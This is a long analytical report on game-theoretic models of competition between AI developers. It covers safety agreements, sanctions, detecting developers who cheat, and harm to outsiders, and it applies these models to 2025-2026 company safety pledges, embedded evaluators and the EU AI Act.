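At a risk of 0.1, two developers that refuse to sign the commitment earn 69 each, while two that sign earn 51 each. If one developer in an industry of punishing signers stops signing, it earns 69 and the others start to copy it. Under an unconditional sanction that slowed the punisher only a little, the same developer would have earned 1.7, and the industry would have stayed careful even though it earned less that way.

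At a risk of 0.6, a lone refuser among signers earns 31, while the signers earn 51. The refuser would earn 61 against a rival who stayed careful, but signers don't stay careful against refusers. A lone signer among refusers also earns 31, the same as everyone else, so it loses nothing by offering to sign. Two signers earn 51 whenever they meet. At a copying strength of 1, a lone signer takes over a population of refusers about one time in four. Without agreements, a lone SAFE developer in the same position earns 0.6 and practically never takes over.

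Copying a rival's last move hardly helps in a short race, because a developer that does this learns about its rival a round too late. A developer that signs a binding commitment has that information before the race starts.

The arrangement depends on signers' willingness to race recklessly against anyone who refuses. People do seem inclined to respond in kind, as participants tended to in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. In the model, responding this way also adds almost no loss, because nearly all of the loss occurs once the first developer skips precautions. That would change if disasters hurt the public, since two reckless developers might well cause more disasters than one.

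Han and colleagues also report a version in which signers stay SAFE when there is no agreement, with similar results for safety. In their explanation of that version, punishing signers still play UNSAFE against refusers, so apparently only the non-punishing signers change. If punishing signers stayed SAFE too, a refuser would earn 61 from them at a risk of 0.6, and the dilemma would return. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, found a related weakness in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with agreements. Refusers can easily exploit players who cooperate even without an agreement. Occasional mistakes about whether to sign expose these players to exploitation, which favours players who cooperate only under an agreement.

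Han and colleagues present the agreement as a way to avoid estimating the risk and the speed advantage. An institution only has to check whether signers keep their word, and developers who copy whoever earns more end up on the right side of the threshold on their own. But payoffs reflect the risk only after some races have ended in disaster, and copying works because developers can watch many races of the same kind. In a race that happens only once, developers would have to guess the risk when deciding whether to sign, much as a regulator would.

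### How one strategy gives way to another

Honest refusers are only part of the population, and at a risk of 0.6 the five strategies replace one another in a cycle.

Honest signers replace developers who refuse to sign, whether or not the signers punish. As under an unconditional sanction, developers who don't punish can replace punishers by chance, and the first cheat to appear among them then almost always takes over.

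How developers can recover from widespread cheating depends on how much speed a punisher loses. If the punisher loses 0.3 units of speed and the cheat loses 1, a lone punishing signer among cheats earns about 72 compared with their 31, and the others soon copy it. If both lose 1 unit, punishing signers can't spread among cheats, as before. But refusers can still replace cheats, because they earn at least as much when most developers cheat. Signers can then spread among the refusers. Under an unconditional sanction there are no refusers, so developers can't recover this way.

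At a risk of 0.1, refusers replace both kinds of signer. When punishing lowers the punisher's payoff only slightly, signers who punish still replace those who cheat, but refusers soon replace the punishers, and no other strategy then does better than refusing.

The table gives the share of time the population is UNSAFE, calculated from these payoffs with a copying strength of 1 and no cost of signing. "Cheap" punishment slows the punisher by 0.3 units and "costly" punishment slows it by 1. Both slow the offender by 1 unit.

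| Risk | Wanted outcome | Cheap, everyone liable | Cheap, signers only | Costly, everyone liable | Costly, signers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | UNSAFE | 1% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | SAFE | 1% | 1% | 100% | 67% |
| 0.9 | SAFE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When punishment is cheap, making only signers liable to it removes the over-regulation at a risk of 0.1 without reducing safety at a risk of 0.6. When punishment is costly, the same rule reduces the safety dilemma but leaves much of it in place.

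### The published simulations

Han and colleagues find that honest refusers dominate in the innovation zone, whether punishment burdens the punisher a little or a lot, so developers there take the risks that benefit them. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, punishing signers dominate. Safe work is more common there when the burden is light, and a heavy burden can leave cheats in the population. In the compliance zone, developers are careful with or without agreements.

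They repeated the comparison for many combinations of how much punishment reduces the punisher's payoff and the offender's. When punishment takes little from the punisher, it causes over-regulation at low risk, but this disappeared when developers could refuse to sign. At a risk of 0.6, agreements reduced UNSAFE work for most of the combinations. The results also held for copying strengths of 0.1 and 10. In a short summary from 2022, Han and colleagues compared three maps of speed and risk, with no sanctions, sanctions on everyone, and sanctions on signers only. Both failures are small only on the map with sanctions on signers only.

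(Readers of the commitment paper need to watch the zone numbers. In several places it has "region III", the innovation zone, where Han and colleagues must mean region I, the compliance zone. One appendix caption has the opposite slip and puts over-regulation in zone I.)

Han and colleagues report that unsigned safe developers become the most common kind at the highest risks, but this result is hard to reproduce. The payoffs favor honest signers instead, because a signer plays UNSAFE against anyone who hasn't signed and takes the prize from an unsigned safe developer. At a risk of 0.9, signing would have to cost about 15 a round before unsigned safe developers did better against an even mix. Han and colleagues include a cost of signing in the model but don't list its value among their parameters. Which kind is more common doesn't change the amount of UNSAFE work, since both kinds are careful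 among themselves.

When an institution replaces the punishing signer and slows down any developer who cheats on an agreement, four strategies remain and the cycle loses its weak point. Signers who don't punish no longer let cheats in, because the institution punishes cheats for them.

With a speed advantage of 1.5 and a penalty of 1 unit of speed, a cheat moves at 0.5, loses to the careful signer and earns little more than 1 a round. Two cheats who meet are both penalised and earn about 11 each at a risk of 0.6, compared with 31 for two refusers. Nobody gains by cheating, so players choose only between signing honestly and refusing, and that choice depends on the collective threshold.

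In faster races the same penalty may be too weak. If the penalty leaves a cheat with a speed *v* above 1, the cheat still beats a careful signer, and cheating on honest signers pays when 2*v*(1 − *p_r*) > 1, or

*p_r* < 1 − 1/(2*v*).

With a speed advantage of 2.5, the dilemma zone starts at a risk of 0.60. Cheating remains attractive up to a risk of 0.67 with a penalty of 1 unit, and up to 0.75 with a penalty of 0.5. This agrees with the simulations, in which the smaller penalty improved safety less in the dilemma zone.

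In the model, an institution can make the penalty as harsh as it likes when only signers are liable, because developers in a low-risk race can avoid it by not signing. If everyone were liable, a harsher penalty would make over-regulation worse.

### What makes a commitment binding

Without a sanction, a cheat can sign the commitment, skip precautions and win the prize. Against an honest signer, the cheat earns 152.4(1 − *p_r*) and the signer gets 0.6, the same payoffs as UNSAFE against SAFE in the original race. At a risk of 0.6 and a copying strength of 1, the population is UNSAFE about 99% of the time, even though every developer is free to sign.

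Han and colleagues call sanctions essential, and distinguish their proposal from soft law, meaning codes of conduct, professional guidelines and other rules that governments do not enforce directly. Joining is voluntary in both cases, but a developer who joins a safety agreement accepts hard consequences for breaking it. Han and colleagues expect legal contracts to provide the enforcement, probably backed by an international institution, since developers may be in different countries. They argue that safety agreements would not need the considerable new legal machinery required by the Windfall Clause, a proposal for developers to promise in advance to share a large part of any huge profits with society.

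The payoffs suggest that sanctions are essential only up to a risk of about 0.67. Above that, the race is a coordination game, and a cheat among honest signers earns less than they do (46 against 51 at a risk of 0.7). A population of cheats can still drift into refusing to sign, and signers can then replace the refusers. At a risk of 0.7, agreements without sanctions reduce UNSAFE work from nearly all the time to about 10% of the time at a copying strength of 0.1, and to almost none at a copying strength of 1. So a non-binding pledge can be enough in the top quarter of the dilemma zone. This again assumes that a signer cannot win the race by skipping precautions once.

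Sanctions can also come from outside the courts. Han and colleagues suggest making violations count against a developer's public reputation. *Words are not Wind* (2023) examines this idea in a prisoner's dilemma where players make joint commitments in public and others judge them by whether they keep their word. In the simulations, high levels of cooperation evolved in almost all cases where the benefit of cooperating exceeded its cost plus the cost of arranging the commitment. It is less clear whether reputation could do the same in a race, because this prisoner's dilemma has no single prize that outweighs everything else, and a developer who has just come to dominate its market may no longer need rivals to trust it.

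Law could also bind developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a different model, in which one company builds a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. In some versions of the model, legal minimums for safety make the product safer and leave both companies better off than they would be without regulation, because the law commits them to choices they would not have made on their own. In other versions, a minimum that is too low leads the first company to invest less in safety, and the product ends up less safe than with no regulation. In the race model, a law requiring everyone to sign the agreement would solve the dilemma in some races, but it would also turn the agreement back into an unconditional sanction and bring back over-regulation in low-risk races.

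### The cost of signing

Han and colleagues allow for a cost *ε* per round of making a commitment, partly because signers give up other options. If both signers pay it, honest signing does better than refusing when

51 − *ε* > 77(1 − *p_r*).

At a risk of 0.6, signing can reduce the payoff by up to 20 a round before refusing becomes more successful. At a risk of 0.4, the limit is just under 5. A reduction of 5 would raise the risk threshold from 0.34 to 0.40 and bring back a small safety dilemma at the low-risk end of the zone, where agreements bring little benefit anyway.

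Han derives the same kind of limit for the prisoner's dilemma. The two players share the cost of an agreement. When punishment is strong enough to deter cheats, signing and complying is viable as long as each player's share is less than what they gain from both cooperating instead of both defecting. If the share is larger, players who refuse to sign take over, and harsher punishment cannot stop them because it applies only to those who signed. Han finds that rewarding players who keep the agreement works for a wider range of costs, and that spending part of the budget on rewarding players just for signing often helps.

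That advice only partly applies to the race, where more signing is not always desirable. At a risk of 0.1, a reward of more than 18 a round for honest signers would outweigh the 18 they lose by being careful. Developers would then sign when they should refuse, and the subsidy would bring back over-regulation. A payment that only covered the cost of signing would avoid this.

A small signing fee can even reduce unsafe development. When signing is free, cheats and refusers earn the same, so cheats can dominate for a long time before refusers replace them by chance. If each developer pays 1 per round whenever an agreement takes effect, two cheats who meet pay for an agreement that neither intends to keep, and refusers do better. With costly punishment and a risk of 0.6, this fee cuts the time the population spends UNSAFE from 67% to about 6%. If willing developers have to pay even when the rival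 refuses, the figure is about 52%, because a lone signer among refusers then starts at a disadvantage. A fee refunded when no agreement results would therefore work much better than a non-refundable one.

The simulations in *Words are not Wind* also show less cooperation when players give up very little to arrange a commitment compared with the benefit, but for a different reason, because more kinds of defecting strategy can spread under those conditions.

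Enforcement also costs money. Han assumes that the fees maintain the institution, and notes that raising such a budget is itself a social dilemma. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) applies the same structure to companies choosing between technologies. A third party organises the agreement, companies pay a fixed cost to join, and each makes its default choice if the other stays out. The agreement can also require one company to compensate the other, because the two may have to choose different technologies, one of which is worth more.

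### Catching cheats

In the commitment model a cheat never escapes notice. Suppose instead that a cheat goes unnoticed for the whole race with probability 1 − *q*, and earns next to nothing if caught. In a short race, cheating on honest signers stops paying when 2*s*(1 − *p_r*)(1 − *q*) < 1, or

*q* > 1 − 1/(2*s*(1 − *p_r*)).

With a speed advantage of 1.5, catching 17% of cheats is enough to deter cheating at a risk of 0.6, but at a risk of 0.4 it takes 44%. Cheating is more tempting at lower risks because the cheat is more likely to keep the prize. At the collective threshold, the required rate is 50% for any speed advantage. If punishing brings the punisher to a halt and the cheat still wins slowly, the required rates at risks of 0.6 and 0.4 rise to about 25% and 69%.

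Punishment can also work when cheating is detected fairly late. If punishing slows the punisher only a little, a signer who punishes still wins the race if it discovers the cheating within the first 36 rounds, by which time the cheat is more than halfway to the prize. If an institution punishes instead, without slowing the honest signer, detection can wait until just before the fiftieth round. After that, the cheat's lead is too large for the penalty to reverse.

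*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar argument about agreements between states, with mechanisms to verify that each side keeps to the terms. Verification probably makes such an agreement more stable, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead and so would gain less by defecting. This is the paper's response to critics who expect states to defect for an advantage in the AI race. It holds only if the agreement controls the risks that led to it for as long as the verification works. A sudden defection remains a concern, and in the race model it would succeed if it came too near the finish for a sanction to take effect.

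An agreement also limits punishment for defecting to those who promised to cooperate, so refusers are safe from it. Han argues that this limit, together with everyone knowing what to expect, ends the abuse of sanctions. But a signer could still falsely accuse another signer. If the accusation succeeded and punishing took little from the accuser's own payoff, the accuser would earn over 70 a round instead of 51. Harsh penalties, which do no harm in the model, would make false accusations more attractive and honest mistakes more damaging.

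### More than two developers

The commitment paper models agreements between two developers. Han and colleagues expect the same qualitative conclusions for larger groups but leave agreements among several developers to future work.

If an agreement takes effect only when everyone in the race signs, the earlier argument still holds. A single refusal makes every developer UNSAFE, and they then share the prize equally. Whether to sign still depends on whether all-SAFE has a higher payoff than all-UNSAFE, so the threshold stays at 1 − 1/*s* for any number of developers. But signers benefit only when nobody refuses. If half of developers are willing to sign, a signer in a five-developer race has four willing rivals only 6% of the time. Safe development would therefore be much harder to start in a large group, even where everyone would gain from it.

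An agreement that bound only its signers would avoid this problem but cause a worse one. In a five-developer race at a risk of 0.6, a developer that refused to sign while the other four signed and were careful would take the whole prize and earn about 60 a round, three times what each would earn if all five were careful. Separate agreements between pairs would not help much either, because a developer that has promised one rival to be careful cannot skip precautions in its race with another if it uses the same product in both.

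## How the diagnosis changes when the assumptions change

In the model, a binding commitment leads two developers to be careful when that raises their own average payoff. The model leaves out the effects on customers and bystanders. This assumption affects the diagnosis most, and if those effects are counted, much of what the model classifies as over-regulation becomes safety worth having.

### Harm to people outside the race

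Suppose each disaster also costs outsiders an amount *h*. Like the payoffs, *h* is averaged over the rounds of the race and measured in units of *B*/(2*W*), which is 50 in the example. This extension is the report's own. Two SAFE developers still earn 1 each. Two UNSAFE developers earn *s*(1 − *p_r*) each, and each causes an expected harm of *p_r* × *h*. Safe development is wanted when

1 > *s*(1 − *p_r*) − *p_r* *h*,

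or

*p_r* > (*s* − 1)/(*s* + *h*).

If outsiders suffer no harm, this is the old collective threshold, 1 − 1/*s*. The table gives the new threshold for a speed advantage of 1.5.

| *h* | Total harm per disaster | Safe development wanted above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.33 |
| 1 | a third of the prize | 0.20 |
| 3 | the whole prize | 0.11 |
| 10 | 3.3 times the prize | 0.04 |

The selection threshold stays at 0.78 because developers copy one another based on payoffs that exclude outsiders' losses. The dilemma zone therefore extends down into the innovation zone, running from 0.04 to 0.78 at *h* = 10.

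At a risk of 0.1, a sanction that made everyone careful lowered each developer's payoff by 18 a round. If *h* is 10, the same sanction also prevents an expected 50 of harm to outsiders per developer each round. The two effects balance when a disaster's harm to outsiders is about 1.2 times the prize. The peer sanction that took little from punishers let them spread at risks where developers preferred speed, so it over-regulated races with risks between 0.07 and 0.34. That range ends at 0.20 when *h* is 1 and disappears when *h* is 10.

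Outsiders can gain from speed too. If finished products are worth as much to the public as to developers, and a disaster destroys both gains, then *h* counts for half as much. The threshold at *h* = 10 is then 0.08 instead of 0.04. Fast, risky work can therefore still be justified if its public benefits are large, but those benefits have to be shown separately because the developers' payoffs don't measure them.

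The analysis so far assumes that any accident that harms the public also ruins the developer, but some may not. If a developer faces no risk itself but has a 10% chance of causing public harm of *h* = 10, society is better off with careful work, because the expected harm of 1 is twice the 0.5 gained from speed. Competition would still favour UNSAFE however likely the accident was, and there would be no compliance zone.

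Voluntary agreements don't solve this. Developers refuse to sign whenever the risk is below their own threshold of 0.33, and in the commitment paper Han and colleagues don't punish refusers. Unwanted risk therefore remains between 0.20 and 0.33 if *h* is 1, and between 0.04 and 0.33 if *h* is 10. Signers also skip precautions when they meet a refuser, which doubles the expected harm to outsiders in that race.

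Paying developers to sign could close the band. At a risk of 0.1, a payment of more than 18 per round brought back over-regulation when only developers' interests counted. With *h* = 10, the same payment would be worth its cost.

Making developers pay for the harm they cause would also work if they could pay. Signing would then become attractive exactly at the new threshold. Without agreements, liability would lower the selection threshold only to 0.54 for *h* = 1 and 0.14 for *h* = 10, because an UNSAFE developer would still take the prize from a SAFE one. But a developer that has just had a disaster has lost everything and cannot pay, so the charge would have to come beforehand, perhaps as compulsory insurance.

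### When a disaster hits the rival

In the race paper, Han and colleagues let an UNSAFE developer's disaster destroy some or all of its SAFE rival's gains, and found that the short-race thresholds did not move. This is because the rival had almost nothing to lose. It had already lost the prize and was earning 0.6 a round, which a shared disaster at a risk of 0.6 reduces to 0.24. The result holds for the rival in that position but has no bearing on harm to the public.

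The test also leaves the payoff of two UNSAFE developers as it was. If either of them could independently cause a disaster that ruined both, each would keep its gains with probability (1 − *p_r*)² instead of 1 − *p_r*. The collective threshold would fall to 1 − 1/√*s*, or 0.18, and the selection threshold to 0.71. (This calculation and those on the prize below are again the report's own.)

### When the winner doesn't take everything

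The clearest published criticism of this family of models concerns the winner-takes-all prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* points out that markets and institutions can also favour cooperation, for example through joint testing or shared safety benchmarks. It also calls the models incomplete because they neglect the social context of AI development.

The selection threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.71 if the developer that finishes second gets a tenth of the prize, and to 0.60 if it gets a quarter. The collective threshold stays at 0.33 because developers who behave alike finish together.

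The diagnosis depends even more on what happens to the prize after a disaster. In the race model, the prize disappears. If the other developer can instead carry on and win it, a SAFE developer facing an UNSAFE rival earns 2*p_r* instead of nothing. Two UNSAFE developers earn *s*(1 − *p_r*²) each if their disasters are independent, since one can often still collect the whole prize when the other has a disaster. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the collective threshold rises to 0.58 and the selection threshold falls to 0.59, so the safety dilemma almost vanishes.

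The right version depends on the kind of disaster. A failure that discredits one company may leave the market to its careful rival, while one that turns the public against the technology leaves no market to win. But harm to outsiders again matters more than this assumption. With *h* = 10, safe development is preferable whenever the risk exceeds 0.05, even if the survivor inherits the prize.

### Companies with unequal influence

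In the basic model, each developer is equally likely to race, and to copy, any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) puts the developers on networks instead. Each one races only its neighbours, adds up its payoffs, and sometimes copies a neighbour that has done better.

On a square grid, where each developer has four neighbours, the results were almost the same as in the basic model, and having eight neighbours made little difference. The results changed on scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many links and most developers have few. UNSAFE work became less common across nearly all the risks and speeds simulated, especially where a developer's neighbours also tended to be linked to each other. The part of the dilemma zone that needs rules shrank but did not disappear.

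The payoffs may explain this. At a risk of 0.6, a SAFE hub with 50 SAFE neighbours earns 51 from each, or 2,550 in total. If it switches to UNSAFE, it earns about 3,050 at first, but its total falls to about 1,540 once its neighbours copy it and become UNSAFE too.

The benefit disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours. It therefore depends on small companies copying whichever company earns the most in total, even if that company earns no more per race. A start-up that wants to become large might well do this, but it might also notice that the giant's profits come from its size and not its safety practices.

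They also made some developers permanently SAFE, starting with those that had the most links. At a risk of 0.5, in the dilemma zone, a small number of careful hubs brought many others with them. At 0.1, most of the remaining developers kept taking the risks that paid off. A regulator unsure of the risk could therefore do fairly well by supervising a few central companies. Too few would not be enough, however, even with extra funding or speed for those chosen. (In a long race, one permanently SAFE developer at the largest hub usually made everyone careful, including where that was unwanted.)

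Unequal influence among developers can reduce the need for rules because it changes how they behave, but it does not change the level of risk at which safety becomes the better choice collectively. A society that counts harm to people outside the race would still want safety at much lower risks than the developers do.

### Regulators and users who make their own choices

In the commitment paper, institutions punish every offence they are meant to punish. In some newer models, regulators are also players and may choose not to. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) describes a game with developers, regulators and users. Developers pay extra to make a safe product. Users decide whether to adopt a product, and in one version they look at the regulators' reputation first. An unsafe product may benefit users less than a safe one, or harm them. The paper also has language models play the roles.

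*Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who choose whether to investigate and whose reports users may follow. It cites an earlier finding that regulation was effective and development safe only if users' trust in developers depended on how well regulators did their job. If users adopt products regardless, developers have little reason to make them safe, and regulators have little reason to regulate well.

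These games have no speed advantage and no prize for finishing first, so they don't test the thresholds. They do suggest a penalty that the race model lacks, which is that customers can refuse the winner's product. By this report's calculation, at a risk of 0.4, users would have to detect and reject about 63% of UNSAFE winners for copying to favour SAFE, assuming nobody else gets the prize when a winner is rejected.

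Whether users could manage that depends on the cost of checking. *Trust or Check?* (2026), which models repeated dealings between users and AI companies, finds that this cost largely determines whether companies develop safely. When it is high, companies can shift more and more risk onto their users, so counting only developers' payoffs is most misleading in that case.

### A weak rule that lowers safety

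A rule can also produce less safety than no rule at all, a failure distinct from both over-regulation and the safety dilemma. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari show how this can happen when one company builds a general-purpose system and another adapts it. Both can make the product safer, customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue.

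In the paper's simplest example, each unit of safety adds 1 to the revenue, which the two companies split equally, and each company pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. With no rules, each adds 0.25, so the product has a safety level of 0.5. Suppose the law requires the second company to ensure that the product's safety level is at least 0.4. If the first company still adds 0.25, it earns 0.25 and pays about 0.06, for a profit of about 0.19. If it adds nothing, the second company must supply all 0.4, and the first earns 0.2 at no cost. The first company therefore stops investing, and the law lowers the product's safety level from 0.5 to 0.4. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe in the same way.

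A higher minimum that covers both companies works much better. If the first company must reach 0.5 and the second must bring the total to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25 from it instead of about 0.19.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari prove that every version of their game has a weak rule that backfires, provided that costs are quadratic and both companies would invest in safety and performance without a rule. They stress that these are existence results, not measurements. The range of harmful minimums can be narrow, and they suggest that competition among builders of general-purpose systems could reduce the effect.

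The problem here comes from passing work along, not from companies racing each other for a prize. In the race model, a regulator should respond to over-regulation by loosening the rule. Here, the regulator should instead raise the minimum or extend it to the first company. Every company complies in both cases, so a regulator could not use inspection records to tell the two problems apart.

### Races with people and with language models

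The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han had no regulators, agreements or harm to outsiders, so it tests only how people behave when left alone. Its three risk levels happen to fall in different zones, with 10% in the innovation zone, 60% in the dilemma zone and 90% in the compliance zone.

Fernández Domingos and Han found that people behaved alike at 60% and 90% but played UNSAFE significantly more often at 10% than at either higher level, with a small to moderate effect. (One figure caption reverses the direction.) This suggests that behaviour may change at the collective threshold, where the model predicts no change. The evidence is weak, because the researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and the difference was not significant in their analysis of play after the first round.

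Language models differed much more from one another. Pham and colleagues compared 60 players from each of seven models with 340 people over the first five rounds. People played UNSAFE 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The rates for the three Gemini models were between 73% and 83%.

GPT-5.4-nano's similarity to the human average means little. Pham and colleagues sorted players by their sequences of moves and found all eleven common patterns among the people, but about half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences matched none of them.

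Claude Opus 5 played UNSAFE in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at high risk. Its overall UNSAFE rate of a third suggests that it also rarely played UNSAFE at 60% risk. If so, its behaviour matched the collectively preferred one at all three risk levels, whereas the evolutionary prediction at 60% is 98% UNSAFE play. This may be easier to achieve when both players are copies of the same model, as they were here, because neither risks facing a rival that behaves differently.

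The wording of the task also had a large effect. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very unwilling, raised UNSAFE play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never played UNSAFE at any risk level when the game was about technology, but did so up to a third of the time when the same game had a different story. When the researchers replaced SAFE and UNSAFE with the letters P and Q, the story affected its play if P meant SAFE but not if Q did. Results this sensitive to wording are weak evidence of how competition would affect companies, or even other language models.

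### Does skipping safety buy speed?

The race model and both experiments assume that an UNSAFE developer is faster, but real precautions may not slow development. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari allow for products in which safety work makes performance more expensive, makes it cheaper, or has no effect on it, and vice versa. The race model covers only the first kind. In the race paper, Han and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe work, once detected, might lengthen the race. If an UNSAFE developer works 1.5 times as fast, it loses its lead when repairs and repeated work add 50% more steps.

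The diagnosis depends heavily on whether skipping precautions makes a developer slightly faster or slightly slower. If it makes the developer 5% faster, competition favours UNSAFE up to a risk of 0.68. If it makes the developer 5% slower, the careful developer wins the race and competition favours SAFE at every risk. An estimate of the effect on speed would have to be very accurate to distinguish these cases, although a developer that believed shortcuts were faster might take them even if they weren't.

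A project's schedule gives a rough upper limit on the speed gained by skipping precautions. Suppose precautions take up two months of a twelve-month project. Skipping them saves at most a sixth of the time, so the speed advantage is at most 1.2 and the developers' collective threshold is at most 0.17. If half of the precautionary work runs alongside other tasks, the threshold drops to 0.08. Developers know these schedules better than regulators do, and a company opposed to a rule has reason to exaggerate the delay.

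The disaster probability, *p_r*, is harder to measure because, as Han notes in *Evolutionary game theory*, the data usually don't exist early in a technology's development. Accident records would also understate *p_r* if developers had taken some precautions, since *p_r* is the probability of disaster when they take none.

Counting harm to outsiders makes the measurement harder still. If only developers' payoffs mattered, a regulator would need to see eight UNSAFE developments in a row without a disaster to show, with 95% confidence, that the risk was low enough to allow UNSAFE work at a speed advantage of 1.5. With *h* = 10, the regulator would need 68, all independent and equally risky. Few AI products stay the same for that long, and developers would have to complete all 68 without precautions before anyone knew whether the risk was acceptable.

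## Applying the diagnosis to AI pledges and laws in 2025 and 2026

There are no agreed figures for the speed advantage or the disaster probability, and both are needed to place the race between today's leading AI companies in a zone. The terms of a pledge or law are easier to judge because they are usually public. In the model, an agreement's effect depends on who signs it, whether signers stay careful against rivals who don't, who would notice a breach, and what the violator would lose. It also depends on whether refusing to sign brings a penalty and whether the rule is stricter where the risk is higher.

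The table answers these questions for four arrangements. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's own framework for catastrophic risks, and version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in AI and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). OpenAI made the same promise. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The last column covers the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since August 2026.

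| | Anthropic's policy | Evaluator pledges | White House accord | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply? | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI | Six companies | Every provider on the EU market |
| Does the promise depend on rivals? | Partly | No | No | No |
| Who would notice a breach? | Staff and outside reviewers | Evaluators the company picks | An internal team and an outside auditor | The Commission |
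| What does a breach cost? | No set penalty | No set penalty | No set penalty | A fine, or losing the EU market |
| Is there a penalty for staying out? | No | No | No | Yes, providers cannot opt out |
| Is it stricter at higher risk? | Yes, by what a model can do | No | No | Yes, mainly by computing power used in training |

The first three are promises with no sanction, which developers in the model can sign and break without losing anything. The EU's rules come closest to an unconditional sanction, although they vary with risk. None of the four is a binding commitment as the model defines it.

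### Anthropic's promise to slow down

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, describes how Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy to pause if its models were about to reach a new level of capability before adequate safeguards were ready. The promise applied whatever other companies did. In the race model, Anthropic is therefore a developer who always plays SAFE and loses the prize to any UNSAFE rival.

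Anthropic gives much the same reason for dropping the promise. It argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also argues that a careful developer who falls behind can no longer do useful safety research, a reason that is not in the model. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

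Under Version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in one year.

In one case, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the other, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to.

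The second situation resembles the model's signer, who is careful with careful rivals and races against the rest. But no rival has promised Anthropic anything in return, and Anthropic decides for itself whether the condition holds, though it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell. The condition is also hard to meet because it applies to "every" relevant competitor. With four such competitors and an independent 80% chance of strong evidence about each, it would hold only 41% of the time. Even if all four were careful, the promise could lapse because one of them could not show it.

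The model has no counterpart to the first situation, because its developers choose a strategy before the race and keep to it. The promise is plausible, since a company that is far ahead can accept some delay, and people in the race experiment also tended to be more careful when ahead. But under this promise, rivals can end Anthropic's caution by catching up.

The change has hurt trust in such promises. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. In the model, a developer can't rewrite an agreement during the race, but Anthropic's board can change its policy at any time if the company publishes the new text. Anthropic (2026) lists three further versions by the end of May, mostly with minor changes. One gave the Long-Term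 Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to approve the choice of outside reviewers. Another clarified that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit, even when the policy doesn't require it.

### Evaluators with no penalty behind them

Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators get desks, badges, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can publish their conclusions, and Anthropic can remove sensitive information but not findings it dislikes. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this lets outsiders verify what Anthropic does without slowing the company down. Amodei's other two steps would slow development, but Anthropic can't take them alone. In one, companies in democratic countries would agree on limits, which would require the US government to exempt them from antitrust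 law. In the other, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments.

In the model, detecting unsafe work deters it only because a penalty follows. An evaluator who finds that a company skipped its precautions can only disclose that. Any deterrent comes from how customers, investors and courts respond, so who controls the published report matters a great deal.

The companies and evaluators argued over who controls what evaluators publish. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters article, cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published as late as 5 October 2026. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before reach their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves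 the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information and does not seek approval over the full text.

The companies have good reason to worry that an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival. In a race decided by a small lead, one leak could set a developer back more than years of precautions would. But Reuters also reports that the information companies want to protect can be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

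Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

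On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It called this a first phase and promised access to unreleased models, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

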